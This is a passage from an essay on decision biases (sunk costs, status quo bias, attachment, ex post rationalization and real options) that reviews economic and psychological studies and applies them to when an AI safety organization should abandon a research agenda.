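Some firms pay for an acquisition with a fixed number of their own shares. If a buyer promises 10 million shares when they trade at $10, the deal costs $100 million at signing. If the shares reach $11 by closing, the cost is $110 million, although the buyer has agreed to nothing new. Deals took an average of 105 days to close. Because good news about the deal itself might raise the share price, Guenzel used only the part of the price change that movements in the whole stock market would predict, after subtracting the market's normal growth. Guenzel then compared deals from the same year that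 happened to meet different market conditions before closing. Characteristics such as a deal's size and the market's first reaction to it did not predict these price shocks, as one would expect if the shocks were effectively random.

A manager who ignored sunk costs would sell an acquired business once it was worth more to another buyer than to the firm, regardless of how market movements before completion had changed the acquisition's cost. Guenzel tested this on 279 businesses that American firms bought and later sold, along with similar ones that they kept. The median price was $99 million. When the cost change due to market movements rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, an increase of about 1.3 percent of the acquirer's market value, the rate at which firms later sold the business fell by 8 to 9 percent.

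A rising market might have made firms keep acquisitions for some other reason, such as a stronger economy. Guenzel checked this with placebo shocks, market movements that could not have changed the price. The first set came from the months just after completion, when the buyer had already paid. The second came from deals that fixed the price in dollars and adjusted the number of shares, so a market rise before completion left the cost unchanged. Neither set predicted later sales of the acquired businesses. These placebos cannot rule out that a higher price itself changed the firm in some relevant way, but the result held when Guenzel controlled for debt, performance and financial constraints.

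Much of the effect depended on whether the chief executive who made the deal was still in office. The same increase in cost reduced the rate of sale by 13 percent while that person was in office and by 7 percent after they left. In one version of the analysis, the later reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The quality of the business and the state of the industry do not change because a chief executive leaves, so it is difficult to explain the difference by either. The result also suggests that a safety organization might learn something by asking a person who did not choose the agenda whether to continue it.

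Guenzel considered whether executives were only protecting their careers from directors who disliked seeing money wasted. The effect was no stronger among young executives, who have the most career ahead of them. It was stronger in smaller firms, and about twice as strong in firms with easy access to money (13 percent) as in firms without it (6 percent). A shortage of funds apparently forces some sales that managers would rather avoid. If nonprofits behave similarly, a generous grant could make it easier to keep a failing agenda.

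The resulting delays were fairly short compared with the years that the typical business in the study stayed with its buyer. Guenzel estimated that a chance rise in a business's price delayed its sale by 87 days on average, with a median of 38. The firms' shares did 3.9 percent worse than their industry during the extra time, though poor performance may have prompted the sale. These figures measure only the effect of the accidental addition to the price. The original price was also a sunk cost, and the study cannot show how much delay it caused.

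### When real payments reverse the effect

Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the opposite of the usual sunk cost bias in the laboratory. Participants invested in a project and then decided whether to invest again to continue it, with real money at stake. The more they had invested at first, the less likely they were to continue. The usual bias reappeared when the scenarios were hypothetical.

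This considerably weakens the evidence from the ski trip and the plane, since people may predict their own behavior badly or give the answer a story seems to call for. It weakens the evidence from the theater experiment and Guenzel's study less, because both involved real choices. Negrini and colleagues suggest that people who dislike losses, or who dislike risk and consider one decision at a time, may be unwilling to risk more after a large first investment.

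Laboratory investors and chief executives differ in ways that might explain the conflict. An executive has to defend a purchase to others for years, while a participant can abandon a bad investment in private. The participant can also see exactly how much has been invested and what it could return. Heath found that people were less likely to abandon a failing project when later investments were hard to track, for example when they had first spent money and were now spending time. In safety research, leaders have committed publicly, most of the investment is staff time, and results are hard to value, so the field probably resembles Guenzel's firms more than Negrini's experiment. That is a guess, since neither study involved research teams. A funder should also watch for the reverse mistake, in which a team drops a nearly finished project because the total spent has become embarrassing.

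The Gwern.net essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* is more skeptical of the psychological explanation, arguing that the convincing examples are mostly in organizations and probably result from causes such as competition. Guenzel's result for departing executives is evidence that psychology plays some part, but the effect on their successors is uncertain enough that organizational causes may contribute too.

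### Defenses of honoring sunk costs

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that it is often rational to consider sunk costs because past spending provides information, affects reputation, and uses up money and time. The search for a hidden flaw is an example of the first reason. The last reason applies to a team with one year of funding left, which may have to finish a one-year project because it can no longer afford a better two-year one.

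All of this is compatible with the four-step argument. In each case the past changes the value of what the organization can do next, so a careful calculation would include it anyway. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon are right that an outsider who sees a team respond to its past spending can't conclude that the team is irrational. But their reasons don't explain what Guenzel found. Market-wide stock movements after signing contained no private information about the acquired business, and because the buyer paid in shares, a higher price didn't leave it with less cash to spend elsewhere.

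Robert Nozick's defense, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), starts from the fact that people know they tend to honor sunk costs. Someone who wants to exercise but expects to be lazy can buy an expensive gym membership so that the thought of wasting it will make them go. A research team might likewise announce a three-year program and invest heavily in it to keep itself from switching to every new trend. Walton, in *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste*, agrees that such reasoning can be a rational form of commitment.

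Doody shows where this defense stops applying. Some people buy an opera ticket to make themselves go whatever their mood on the night, and others buy one so that they can go if they feel like it. Only the first group is binding its future self, while the second is making a bet. Doody thinks Britain and France made a bet when they built Concorde, the supersonic airliner, because they presumably wanted it only if it would be profitable. Most research agendas are also bets, because a team chooses one that looks promising and does not want to be held to it if it stops looking promising. Commitment helps the team resist boredom and fashion, but the team should still respond to evidence against its agenda.

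Thomas Kelly goes further in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), arguing that although we can't change what happened, we can affect what it was for. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of Kelly's examples, in which someone prefers that the sacrifices others made to bring about something valuable not be in vain. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) describes this as giving past actions a "redemptive value". If a colleague spent two years building a dataset, the wish that this work not be wasted is not obviously foolish, because the dataset will contribute to a success under one option and not under the other.

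I think a defender of the four-step argument can accept such wishes as part of what an option is worth.

 

But the wish to redeem these sacrifices gives little support to a project that will probably fail, because only success would redeem them. The purpose of the sacrifices also matters. If the nonprofit's staff took low salaries to make AI safer, rather than to prove one method right, successful monitors would honor their sacrifice better than a failed attempt to finish the original work.

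Doody's own defense rests on the wish to look competent. You suffer what Doody calls *diachronic misfortune* if your choices over time lead to an outcome you like less than another you could have reached by choosing differently. If you buy a $100 opera ticket and then stay at home, the misfortune is plain, because you could have stayed at home and kept the money. If you go, you can let people think you wanted to all along. By contrast, nobody who has rented a raincoat for a camping trip feels they must wear it in bright sunshine, because everyone can see that the forecast was wrong and wearing the coat wouldn't hide the misfortune.

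According to Doody, people feel pressure to honor sunk costs when doing so lets them tell a plausible and flattering story about themselves. They want to tell such a story for its own sake, much as they like sweet things, but the desire developed because others prefer partners who are predictable and do not lose bets. Acting on this desire need not be irrational, as long as nothing more important outweighs it.

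That may be a fair defense of someone who sits through an opera, since they bear the consequences themselves. But the director of a safety organization is spending a funder's money on a public problem, and a decision that protects the director's image may be rational for the director and still be wrong for the organization. Hiding a failure also keeps other teams from learning that the method didn't work. The raincoat example suggests a partial remedy. If the organization says publicly at the start which results would count as failure, the director will have less to gain later by carrying on.

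### A reputation for finishing

These defenses are easiest to compare in a case where reputation matters. Suppose a team has spent two years on a set of safety tests for AI models and needs six more months to finish. New evidence suggests that the finished tests will be worth only 20 units, while the team could spend those six months on other work worth 50. The team is inclined to finish the tests anyway, partly because it is known for finishing what it starts.

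A reputation can be worth protecting. Story (2022), in *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, points out that honoring past costs can be a signal to others, and funders and partners need to know whom they can rely on. But the team has to estimate the benefit, which here would have to exceed 30 units to justify finishing the tests. If the team expects five later funding decisions, each worth 40 units, and dropping the tests would reduce its chance of success in each by 5 percentage points, protecting its reputation is worth 10 units. Finishing then has a total value of 30 units, compared with 50 for the other work. The two options would be equal if the reduction were 15 percentage points per decision.

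The two years of spending do not appear in this calculation. The team's reputation depends mostly on what it promised and who relied on it. If a company has delayed its own testing because the team said the tests would be ready, breaking that promise does harm no matter how long the team has worked on them. If nobody was relying on the tests, two years of work does not oblige the team to deliver them.

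It also matters what the funders would think if they knew everything the team knows. Some might still prefer a team that always delivers, but others would trust the team more for having stopped when the evidence changed. With funders of the second kind, finishing protects the team's reputation only as long as they don't find out why it should have stopped. This is the concealment that Doody describes, and the team is using the funders' money to do it.

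The team may also have a better option than finishing or switching immediately. Suppose it spent a quarter of the six months releasing the usable tests and explaining why it was stopping, then spent the remaining time on the new work. If this secured half the value of the tests and 8 of the 10 units of reputation, the total would be 10 + 8 + 37.5, or 55.5 units. That is more than the team would get by switching immediately, and nearly twice what it would get by finishing.

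## Status quo bias, attachment and rationalization

Past spending aside, the nonprofit's director might keep the old method because it is the current one, because they badly want it to succeed, or because dropping it would mean admitting that they should have chosen something else. These motives affect different parts of a decision, though people often lump them together. Status quo bias makes the director favor the current method even when they judge the evidence correctly. *Attachment*, a personal stake in a project's success, changes how the director reads the evidence. *Rationalization* changes what the director believes or wants, so that an earlier choice looks right. A funder who mistakes one for another may choose the wrong remedy, such as replacing a director whose successor will behave the same way.

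### A preference for what is already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students read that they had inherited a sum of money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. Others read that most of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that moving it would incur no significant tax or commission. In the first group, 32 percent chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 percent among students whose inheritance was already mostly in those bonds, and 21 percent among those whose inheritance was mostly in another investment.

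A simple formula summarizes the results across the main questions. If N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is in place, then

share when the option is in place = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when a different option is in place = 0.83N

Status quo bias works as if 17 people in every 100 kept whatever they had and the other 83 chose as they would have anyway. An option that half of people would choose over a single alternative gets about 59 percent if it is already in place. One that only 10 percent would choose gets about 25 percent. The bias can therefore decide a close choice, but it will not usually save an option that nearly everyone would otherwise reject.

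The results were less consistent when students had made the earlier choice themselves. In an exercise about leasing aircraft for two years, with no charge for switching, the first year's choice clearly influenced the second in two versions but not in two others. In the clearest version, 87 percent of students leased a large fleet in the first year when the forecast was good. After a bad year, only 66 percent did so when the forecast was equally good.

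Outside the laboratory, the bias is hard to separate from good reasons for staying. Samuelson and Zeckhauser warn that "status quo inertia is not itself evidence of status quo bias", because people who stay may still prefer what they have. They therefore compared long-standing Harvard employees with newcomers, who had no health plan in place. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the plan that dominated then, compared with 12 percent of recent enrollees. Only about 3 percent of employees switched plans in a typical year.

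This is good evidence of inertia, but weaker evidence of bias. Long-standing employees may have had doctors they wanted to keep, which is a switching cost that newcomers did not face. When the dominant plan's provider introduced a cheaper version that still let members choose their doctor, about 5 percent of all enrollees moved to it within a year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied a teachers' pension scheme whose members could change, at no cost, how they split future contributions between two funds. Only 28 percent had ever done so. But new and long-standing members of the same age mostly chose similar splits, so there is little sign that long-standing members were keeping a split they would no longer have chosen.

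In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the questions in two online experiments with just over 600 Americans. They found the bias again in three. It was strongest in a question about dividing a road safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. The fourth question, about the color of a new car, showed little or no consistent bias.

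The failure is informative. Changing the color took only a word to the dealer, and most people know which colors they like. In the other questions, participants could still imagine difficulties that the text did not rule out, such as moving house for a new job. Some of what researchers call status quo bias may therefore be a response to switching costs, although Xiao and colleagues could not test this. Their experiments also varied only how they described the options, and did not involve anyone's real past choices. A safety team's loyalty to an agenda it has pursued for years probably owes more to other causes. (The reversal test, which a later section explains, is one way to check for the bias itself.)

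### Letting a coin decide

None of these experiments shows whether people would be better off if they made a change. Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, investigated this with a website where people could toss a virtual coin to help with a difficult decision, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship, go back to school or dye their hair. Levitt analyzed 22,511 tosses, after removing those with technical problems, and surveyed participants two and six months after they tossed the coin.

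Many people followed the coin toss. Those assigned to change were about 25 percent more likely to report having made a change than those assigned to stay as they were. For important decisions, those assigned to change were also happier six months later. Because the toss was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start. People who are truly torn should on average do equally well either way, so Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a news release about the research, Levitt recommended choosing change whenever you can't decide.

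This advice warrants caution for several reasons. Many participants came through the Freakonomics podcast and blog or through newspaper articles, and few people would consider letting a coin decide whether they should divorce. Participants also reported their own happiness. Completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six. If people who had followed the coin and regretted it were less willing to answer, change would look better than it was. Levitt examined such problems and thought they were more likely to exaggerate the coin's influence on behavior than the effect of change on happiness.

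A safety organization differs from these participants in other ways. People who visit a website for help with a decision have probably been putting it off for some time, so the study mostly concerns waits that were already long. A director who expects a decisive result next month has a much better reason to wait. The happiness of the person deciding is also the wrong measure of a research agenda. Even so, the study is some evidence against the common assumption that the status quo is the safe choice when the arguments are evenly balanced.

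### Waiting for information that will not matter

People sometimes wait for news that cannot affect what they do. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir showed this in 1992 by asking students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap vacation in Hawaii. When the students knew they had passed, 54 percent bought the vacation, and when they knew they had failed, 57 percent did. But when the result would arrive only after the offer expired, 32 percent bought it and 61 percent paid a $5 fee to hold the price until they knew. Tversky and Shafir asked another group to consider both results, and two-thirds made the same choice either way. This suggests that the result mattered to the decisions of only about a third of students, far fewer than the 61 percent who paid to wait for it.

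Their explanation was that people want a reason for what they do. A student who has passed can go to Hawaii to celebrate, and one who has failed can go to recover, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

A safety team can easily do the same. Suppose new timeline forecasts are due in six months. The director will move the team to monitors either way, because monitors are urgent if timelines are shorter and because there will be time to build them well if timelines are longer. The forecasts can't change the decision, so waiting for them has no option value, even though they concern an important question. In the earlier example of the two agendas, a team that waited six months and then moved regardless lost 7 of the 18 units it could have gained. The delay can still feel responsible to the director because the forecasts will make the move easier to explain.

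Some people may dislike making decisions. Schade and Snir (2020), in *A lab test on the decision not to decide*, ran an experiment in which participants decided with real money when to invest and when to get out. How participants handled the stress of deciding, together with their attitudes to risk, helped predict when they got out. Disliking decisions is different from status quo bias, because a person who avoids decisions need not prefer the current project. In a small nonprofit where one person decides, that person's temperament could add months to a delay.

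### Attachment and bad news

In *Equity stakes and exit*, Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017) designed a laboratory experiment in which they could calculate how much delay in closing a firm was rational. They assigned each participant a firm that was either highly profitable or not, and the participant had to infer which from noisy performance figures. Some participants, called entrepreneurs, received the firm's profits and decided when to close it. Others, called advisors, saw the same figures and recommended when to close it, but received none of the profits. The researchers paid both groups for accurately estimating the chance that their firm was highly profitable.

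In the experiment, entrepreneurs closed unprofitable firms too late, while advisors recommended closing them at nearly the best time on average. The best time already accounts for the option value of waiting, so that value cannot explain the entrepreneurs' extra delay. Nor can sunk costs or office politics, which were absent from the experiment.

Beliefs accounted for much of the difference. Both groups responded more strongly to good news than to bad, but the imbalance was greater among the entrepreneurs, who responded to good news about as much as the advisors did and to bad news less. The entrepreneurs also wanted to be more certain that a firm was unprofitable before closing it. Given their overly optimistic beliefs, however, their decisions were nearly optimal.

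Elfenbein and colleagues concluded that this pattern fits motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes influence their beliefs, not status quo bias. A general preference for leaving things as they are would not explain why a stake in the firm weakened only the response to bad news. The entrepreneurs also had a reason to be accurate, because they lost pay by misjudging their firm and lost more by keeping it open. A safety researcher who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe may likewise misread the evidence about their own method.

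Discounting bad news can do more than slow a decision down. Suppose a director initially gives a method a 50 percent chance of working and will drop it if that estimate falls below 20 percent. Tests give good results 60 percent of the time if the method works and 40 percent if it does not. Each good result should multiply the odds that the method works by 1.5, and each bad result should divide them by 1.5.

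In fact the method does not work, and twenty tests produce a typical 8 good results and 12 bad ones. The four extra bad results should lower the director's estimate of the chance that it works to about 16 percent, and the director should stop. But if the director gives bad results only half their proper weight, the 12 count as 6, leaving two more good results than bad. The director then thinks the method is 69 percent likely to work. Twenty more tests with the same results would raise that to about 84 percent. On average, anyone who gives bad results less than two-thirds of their proper weight will become more confident in this method as they run more tests.

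Such a director can honestly say they are waiting for more evidence, but for them, more evidence will probably just strengthen the case for staying.

### Do researchers behave like entrepreneurs?

Researchers rarely share in the profits from a research agenda. Their stake is mostly career and identity, including promotions, friendships, and a reputation for believing in a method before anyone else. It is uncertain how far the experiment's results apply to them.

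An experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe, suggests that choosing something can make people value it more, even when it is worth no more money than the alternatives. Each of 27 people held a different football card, and one card drawn at random would win $50. People who were given a card wanted an average of $1.96 to give it up, close to its expected value of $1.85. People who had picked their own card wanted an average of $8.67, although every card had the same chance of winning.

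The history of science provides looser support. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, drawing on the historian Thomas Kuhn, recount that astronomers saw Uranus repeatedly over 90 years without recognizing it as a planet, because they assumed that part of the sky had no planets. They add that investments in an outdated theory are sunk costs for science as a whole, but that an individual scientist may find it impossible to start again. A researcher who resists a change of agenda may therefore be judging their own interests correctly. The organization should count the cost of retraining them, but should not treat their loss of status as evidence that the old method works.

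Safety research probably leaves more room for motivated reasoning than the experiment did. The entrepreneurs received numerical signals they could not influence. Researchers choose which tests to run, help decide what counts as failure, and can often blame a bad result on a poor implementation or an AI system that was too weak. But critics and rival groups can challenge them, and researchers who can apply their skills to a new method have less to lose by switching. Whether these factors outweigh the extra room for motivated reasoning is a guess.

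It is also hard to find people to fill the role of the advisors, who saw everything the entrepreneurs saw. Few outsiders know a specialized agenda that well, and those who do may be attached to a competing one.

Elfenbein and colleagues suggest using automated decision rules, avoiding equity-based pay, and recruiting managers who are less prone to overestimate what they know. A safety organization could approximate an automated rule by writing down its exit trigger before the results arrive. Someone without a stake in the method should then score the results, or the same bias could affect whether the team thinks it has reached the trigger.

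### The benefits of commitment

An attached director might reply that commitment also makes a project more likely to succeed. People who believe in their work put more effort into it, persuade others to join, and carry on through setbacks that would discourage a neutral observer. The experiment could not capture this benefit, because hard work could not make an unprofitable firm profitable. That same feature let Elfenbein and colleagues rule out overconfidence in one's own ability as a cause of the delay.

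People remember the stubborn researchers who were right, but nobody keeps a comparable list of those who spent their careers on something that failed. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others, for example, are famous for working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had lost interest, and today's AI systems descend from that work.

Commitment can be valuable without justifying unlimited delay. Suppose success is worth 100 units, and a detached team has a 20 percent chance of succeeding while an attached team has a 30 percent chance. Commitment then adds 10 units of expected value. If the project fails, the detached team stops on time, but the attached team carries on and loses 2 units of other work each month. Since the attached team has a 70 percent chance of failing, the expected loss is 1.4 units per month of excess delay. Commitment is therefore a net benefit only if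 that delay is shorter than about seven months. With the nonprofit's eight months of excess delay, the harm would slightly outweigh the benefit.

The benefit also depends on the kind of work. A company's decision to adopt a monitoring tool may depend heavily on how hard the tool's developers push for it, but whether a method that explains small AI models will also explain large ones depends mostly on the models. Effort can help a team find out sooner, but if the method fails on large models, a determined team is in much the same position as an entrepreneur with an unprofitable firm.

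An organization can try to keep the benefits of commitment by letting committed people run a project while someone else decides when to end it. But people might work less hard on a project they don't control. A fixed period in which nobody will reconsider the project could help, provided it is short compared with the time in which the work could still be useful.

### Beliefs that vindicate an earlier choice

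Rationalization begins with a choice that looks mistaken in hindsight. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, proposed a mathematical model of it. A person takes an action a₁, learns the state of the world s, and then takes a second action a₂. In standard theory, the person picks the second action that maximizes their material utility, u, which represents what they really want. In this model they also adopt a *rationale*, v, a set of preferences or beliefs that they could plausibly hold. They choose a₂ and v together to maximize

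(1 − γ) × u(a₁, a₂, s) + γ × [v(a₁, a₂, s) − the highest v they could have reached by choosing differently from the start]

The bracketed term measures regret according to the rationale. It is zero if the rationale makes everything the person did look right, and negative otherwise. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the person cares about having been right.

Eyster and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and on the day of the game there is a snowstorm. Seeing the game is worth $180 to him, but driving through the storm is as bad as losing $200. He loses $100 if he stays home and the equivalent of $120 if he goes, so he should stay home.

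But if Bob stays at home, he is $100 worse off than if he had never bought the ticket, whatever he tells himself about basketball. He can't avoid regretting the purchase, and his total utility is −100. If he goes, he can persuade himself that he loves basketball enough to value the game at $300. Buying the ticket and driving through the storm then seems no worse than staying at home without a ticket, so his regret disappears. Only the material loss remains, with a weight of 1 − γ, so his total utility is −120 × (1 − γ). This is better than −100 if γ is greater than one-sixth.

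Bob would be more willing to waste a cheaper ticket. If he had paid $40, going would still be $20 worse than staying at home, but he would have less regret to escape, so he would go only if γ exceeded one-third. The model therefore produces a sunk cost effect.

It also predicts when the effect should disappear. If Bob got the ticket free and lost $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, he would stay home, because he made no choice that he needs to defend. He would also cut his losses if he had bought a financial contract for $100 and could use it only by losing another $20. He can exaggerate his love of basketball, but he can't persuade himself that he prefers to lose more money. People therefore rationalize only when they are responsible for an apparent mistake and can find a believable excuse.

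### A team that needs long timelines

The model also covers people who change their beliefs instead of their tastes. Suppose a team chose the theoretical agenda, A, when it thought long timelines were 85 percent likely. A is worth 200 units if the team finishes it and timelines are long, and nothing otherwise. The team could have produced 100 units by now on the monitoring agenda, B, and can still produce 60 by switching now.

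New evidence has reduced the chance of long timelines to 20 percent. Finishing A is now worth 40 units and moving to B is worth 60, so the team should move. But moving would mean accepting that starting with B would have been better by 100 units. If the team instead comes to believe that long timelines are at least 80 percent likely, then finishing A looks worth at least 160 units, as much as it could have gained by choosing B at the beginning. Like Bob, the team will give up 20 units of real benefit to escape 100 units of regret if γ is greater than one-sixth.

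The team will probably say it is staying on A because timelines are long. This is a rationalized wait, because the team adopted that belief to justify its earlier choice. The team may be sincere, and its argument would be good if the belief were true.

Clearer evidence makes staying on A harder to rationalize. If nobody could plausibly put the chance of long timelines above 50 percent, staying would remove only part of the regret, and the team would stay only if γ exceeded one-third. If nobody could plausibly put it above 30 percent, staying would not reduce the regret, and the team would move. As a rule of thumb, Eyster and colleagues suggest counting a rationale as plausible if some people with full information would act on it. Experts still disagree widely about timelines, so a safety team has many plausible rationales.

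A team that chose B would have the opposite temptation. If the evidence turned toward long timelines, the team might exaggerate every sign of rapid progress to defend its decision to build monitors. Rationalization favors the team's earlier choice, whether or not it was the cautious one.

The theory also predicts "sticky" choices. People who face the same decision twice will respond too little to what they learned in between, because changing their answer would suggest that the first one was wrong. Someone who learns the same facts before choosing has no earlier choice to defend and responds fully. This applies to forecasts too. Eyster and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people's later estimates stayed too close to their earlier ones. A director who has published a timeline forecast may therefore revise it too slowly, even with no money or project at stake.

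The same formula can describe an organization in which nobody deceives themselves. Suppose a board judges its director's past decisions, and the director has some influence over the standard it uses. Then u is the board's usual standard, v is another standard it would accept, and γ is the director's influence. A perfectly rational director may continue a failing project because they can persuade the board to judge it by another standard, such as its contribution to basic understanding. A nonprofit has this kind of influence when it proposes its own measures of success to its funders.

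Some evidence supports the central role of responsibility. Eyster and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen in which sunk costs affected people substantially more when they were responsible for the initial investment. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report a classroom exercise about a new product that was doing badly after a year. About 60 percent of students who had themselves decided to launch it wanted to continue, compared with about 35 percent of students who read that other managers had launched it. But the first group had also read the very favorable original case for the product, so responsibility may not explain the whole difference.

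### What each explanation predicts

If the nonprofit's director stays with the old method too long, each explanation predicts something different about what will happen when circumstances change.

| | Status quo bias | Attachment | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Anyone who finds the method in place | Anyone with a stake in its success | People who chose it and now face signs of a mistake |
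| How they treat evidence | They may judge it correctly | They give bad news too little weight | They favor beliefs that justify the original choice |
| A new director who inherits the method | Still favors it | Favors it if their standing depends on it | Has no earlier choice to defend |
| The old director's advice to a new organization | Sound | Too favorable to the method | Too favorable to the method |

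The last row depends on whether the error affects the director's judgment of the evidence. A director with only status quo bias can see that monitors are better and will recommend them to a group that has not yet chosen a method, but one who has misjudged the evidence will make the same mistake when advising that group.

Real cases will often be mixed. In Guenzel's merger study, the estimated effect shrank but did not disappear after the responsible chief executive left, so rationalization may explain only part of it. A new director of the nonprofit may also soon acquire the old director's motives. After renewing the grant for the old method and praising it in public, they have a stake in its success and a decision of their own to defend. A board that wants a fresh opinion should ask for it before then.

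## When an open-ended research agenda counts as an option

In the earlier example of a project that paid 10 a year, the owner was right to carry on because they could stop if the payment fell to 5. That plan was worth 120.7, compared with 120 for stopping immediately. But if the owner would keep going after a bad year, the plan is worth only 118.3. With these figures, carrying on is the better choice only if there is at least a 70 percent chance that the owner will stop after a bad year. People who overestimate their willingness to quit will therefore overvalue keeping a project.

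Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, turned this into a general objection. In their field, business strategy, it had become popular to describe investments made in stages as real options. They thought the description was often wrong, especially for projects that can keep changing direction, as research can.

### Why research is hard to abandon

Someone who pays $5 for the right to buy a share at $100 can lose no more than $5, because they can let the right lapse if the share stays below $100. Adner and Levinthal start from the premise that this protection comes from being able to walk away, not from paying in small amounts. A team that spends $1 million a year for ten years and was never going to stop has committed $10 million, just as if it had paid the full amount on the first day.

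A stock option is easy to walk away from because the holder can't make the share more valuable by working on it, the market publishes the share's price, and the contract has an expiry date. But research staff learn what a method can do only by working on it, and their work changes what it can do. Adner and Levinthal call this "act and see", as opposed to "wait and see".

People doing the work can also redirect it. A technique that fails on one kind of AI system might work on another, and a tool that is useless for its intended purpose may suit a different one. Bad results often reveal such possibilities, which can become the main reason to continue a project even if nobody had thought of them when it began.

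Nor can anyone prove that a project has failed. Adner and Levinthal contrast this with Karl Popper's view that tests can refute a scientific theory but never prove it true. A single success proves that a method can work, but an unsuccessful attempt shows only that these people did not make it work with this much time and money. The earlier search for a hidden flaw had to end by the tenth component because the AI system had only ten. Open-ended research has no such limit, because someone can always suggest another approach to try.

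The last premise is that research has no expiry date. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that starts a project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to continue it. Without a set end date, staff and managers have to negotiate when to stop, and the result may depend on who has more influence. The missing date also distorts the valuation, because an option that lasts longer is worth more on paper.

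Adner and Levinthal conclude that the chance to stop after each investment does not by itself make a series of investments an option. A team that has renewed its agenda every year for ten years had ten chances to stop, but those chances limited its losses only if it would have stopped after bad results. If a funder assumes a timely exit that will not happen, an option calculation can justify a project that does more harm than good. Adner and Levinthal accept the mathematics of options and think it suits well-specified investments such as an overseas factory.

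Later work suggests that the lack of a market price matters too. An investor in a stock option knows today's share price but not next year's, whereas a research director can't be sure what an agenda is worth even now. Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2018), in *Toward a behavioral theory of real options*, built a computer model with uncertainty about both present and future value. Although greater uncertainty makes an option more valuable in standard theory, it can make the option less valuable in their model, so a firm sometimes does better by committing to one path. This is probably because a firm that misreads its own results will drop some good projects and keep some bad ones. A safety team therefore can't defend its flexibility just by pointing out how uncertain the field is.

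### Holding an option and being one

Adner and Levinthal distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive who oversees many projects holds the option on each and can end one without serious consequences. The people who work on a project, who are the option, see less of what else the firm could do with the money, and their careers may suffer if the project ends. They are therefore slow to give up when the results are bad, even if they read those results correctly.

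Project staff fear abandoning something that would have worked, while executives also have to consider what else the staff and money could be doing. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but repeatedly spared.

Suppose a funder supports twenty safety groups with grants of equal size, and one of them is the nonprofit with the old method. If the funder ends that grant, it frees 5 percent of its budget and still has nineteen groups. If the nonprofit ends its only agenda, it may have to dismiss most of its staff and explain its new purpose to every supporter. In practice, the funder holds the option, and the nonprofit's director and staff are part of what it can drop, even though the director has the authority to stop the agenda.

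The funder's position is better only if it actually declines to renew some grants. A two-year grant has an expiry date, which research lacks, but a funder that renews nearly every grant regardless of results has in effect made twenty long commitments. Its staff can also become attached to a grant, since the person who recommended it may not want to report that it failed. Ending the grant is harder still if the nonprofit gets most of its income from this funder and could close without it.

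Some resistance to change would remain even if nobody feared for their job. In an influential 1984 theory of organizational inertia, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that people prefer to deal with organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organizations achieve this by repeating the same routines, which also make them hard to change. Reliable organizations are more likely to survive, so the survivors tend to be inert. When an organization changes a core feature, such as its purpose or main technology, the danger is especially great because it loses the benefit of experience and again faces the risks of a new organization.

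Hannan and Freeman measured inertia relative to how fast an organization's surroundings change. A nonprofit that takes eighteen months to change agendas would be nimble in a field that changes every twenty years, but it is inert in AI safety, where timeline forecasts can move by a year within a few months.

This theory is about which organizations survive, not which do the most good. The nonprofit's routines may be helping it survive while making it less useful. Replacing the director might change little, because the new one would inherit the same routines. The theory also gives a funder some reason to pay a new group to build monitors instead of pressing the old group to convert, although the new group would have to survive its own early years.

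Studies of computer projects show how people justify continuing with a failing project. Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Project Escalation*, reviewed 15 published cases of large information systems in trouble. They found that the projects persisted because decision-makers drew on several accepted kinds of justification at different stages. *Information Technology Project Escalation*, an in-depth case study, divides the process into three phases: drift, a series of small adaptations that don't work, and continuation that people rationalize. The middle phase is troubling for research because, to the people involved, small adaptations that don't work look much like ordinary science.

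### The replies

*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) argues that Adner and Levinthal defined options far too narrowly. A firm can also respond to news by changing a project's size, delaying it, or putting its results to another use. McGrath and colleagues consider an investment to lack option value only if it creates no future choices and gives the firm no special access to later opportunities, and few research projects meet both conditions.

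They also objected to fixing the conditions for abandonment in advance, because people can write such conditions only from what they know at the start. They imagined a firm that sends a ship up an unexplored river to look for gold. The captain must choose a route around an island, and one leads to a waterfall. The explorers eventually find the gold closer to the coast than anyone expected, so the firm changes its plan and extracts it by railroad instead of by boat. A rule based on the original map could have ended the expedition too soon.

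McGrath and colleagues agreed that organizations often fail to stop bad projects, but they blamed management rather than the theory. They listed remedies besides fixed criteria, such as publicly limiting spending, changing the managers, and having projects evaluated by people who didn't start them. They cited a study of the troubled baggage system at Denver's airport, where comparing the project's value with earlier expectations was only one part of how the organization backed out.

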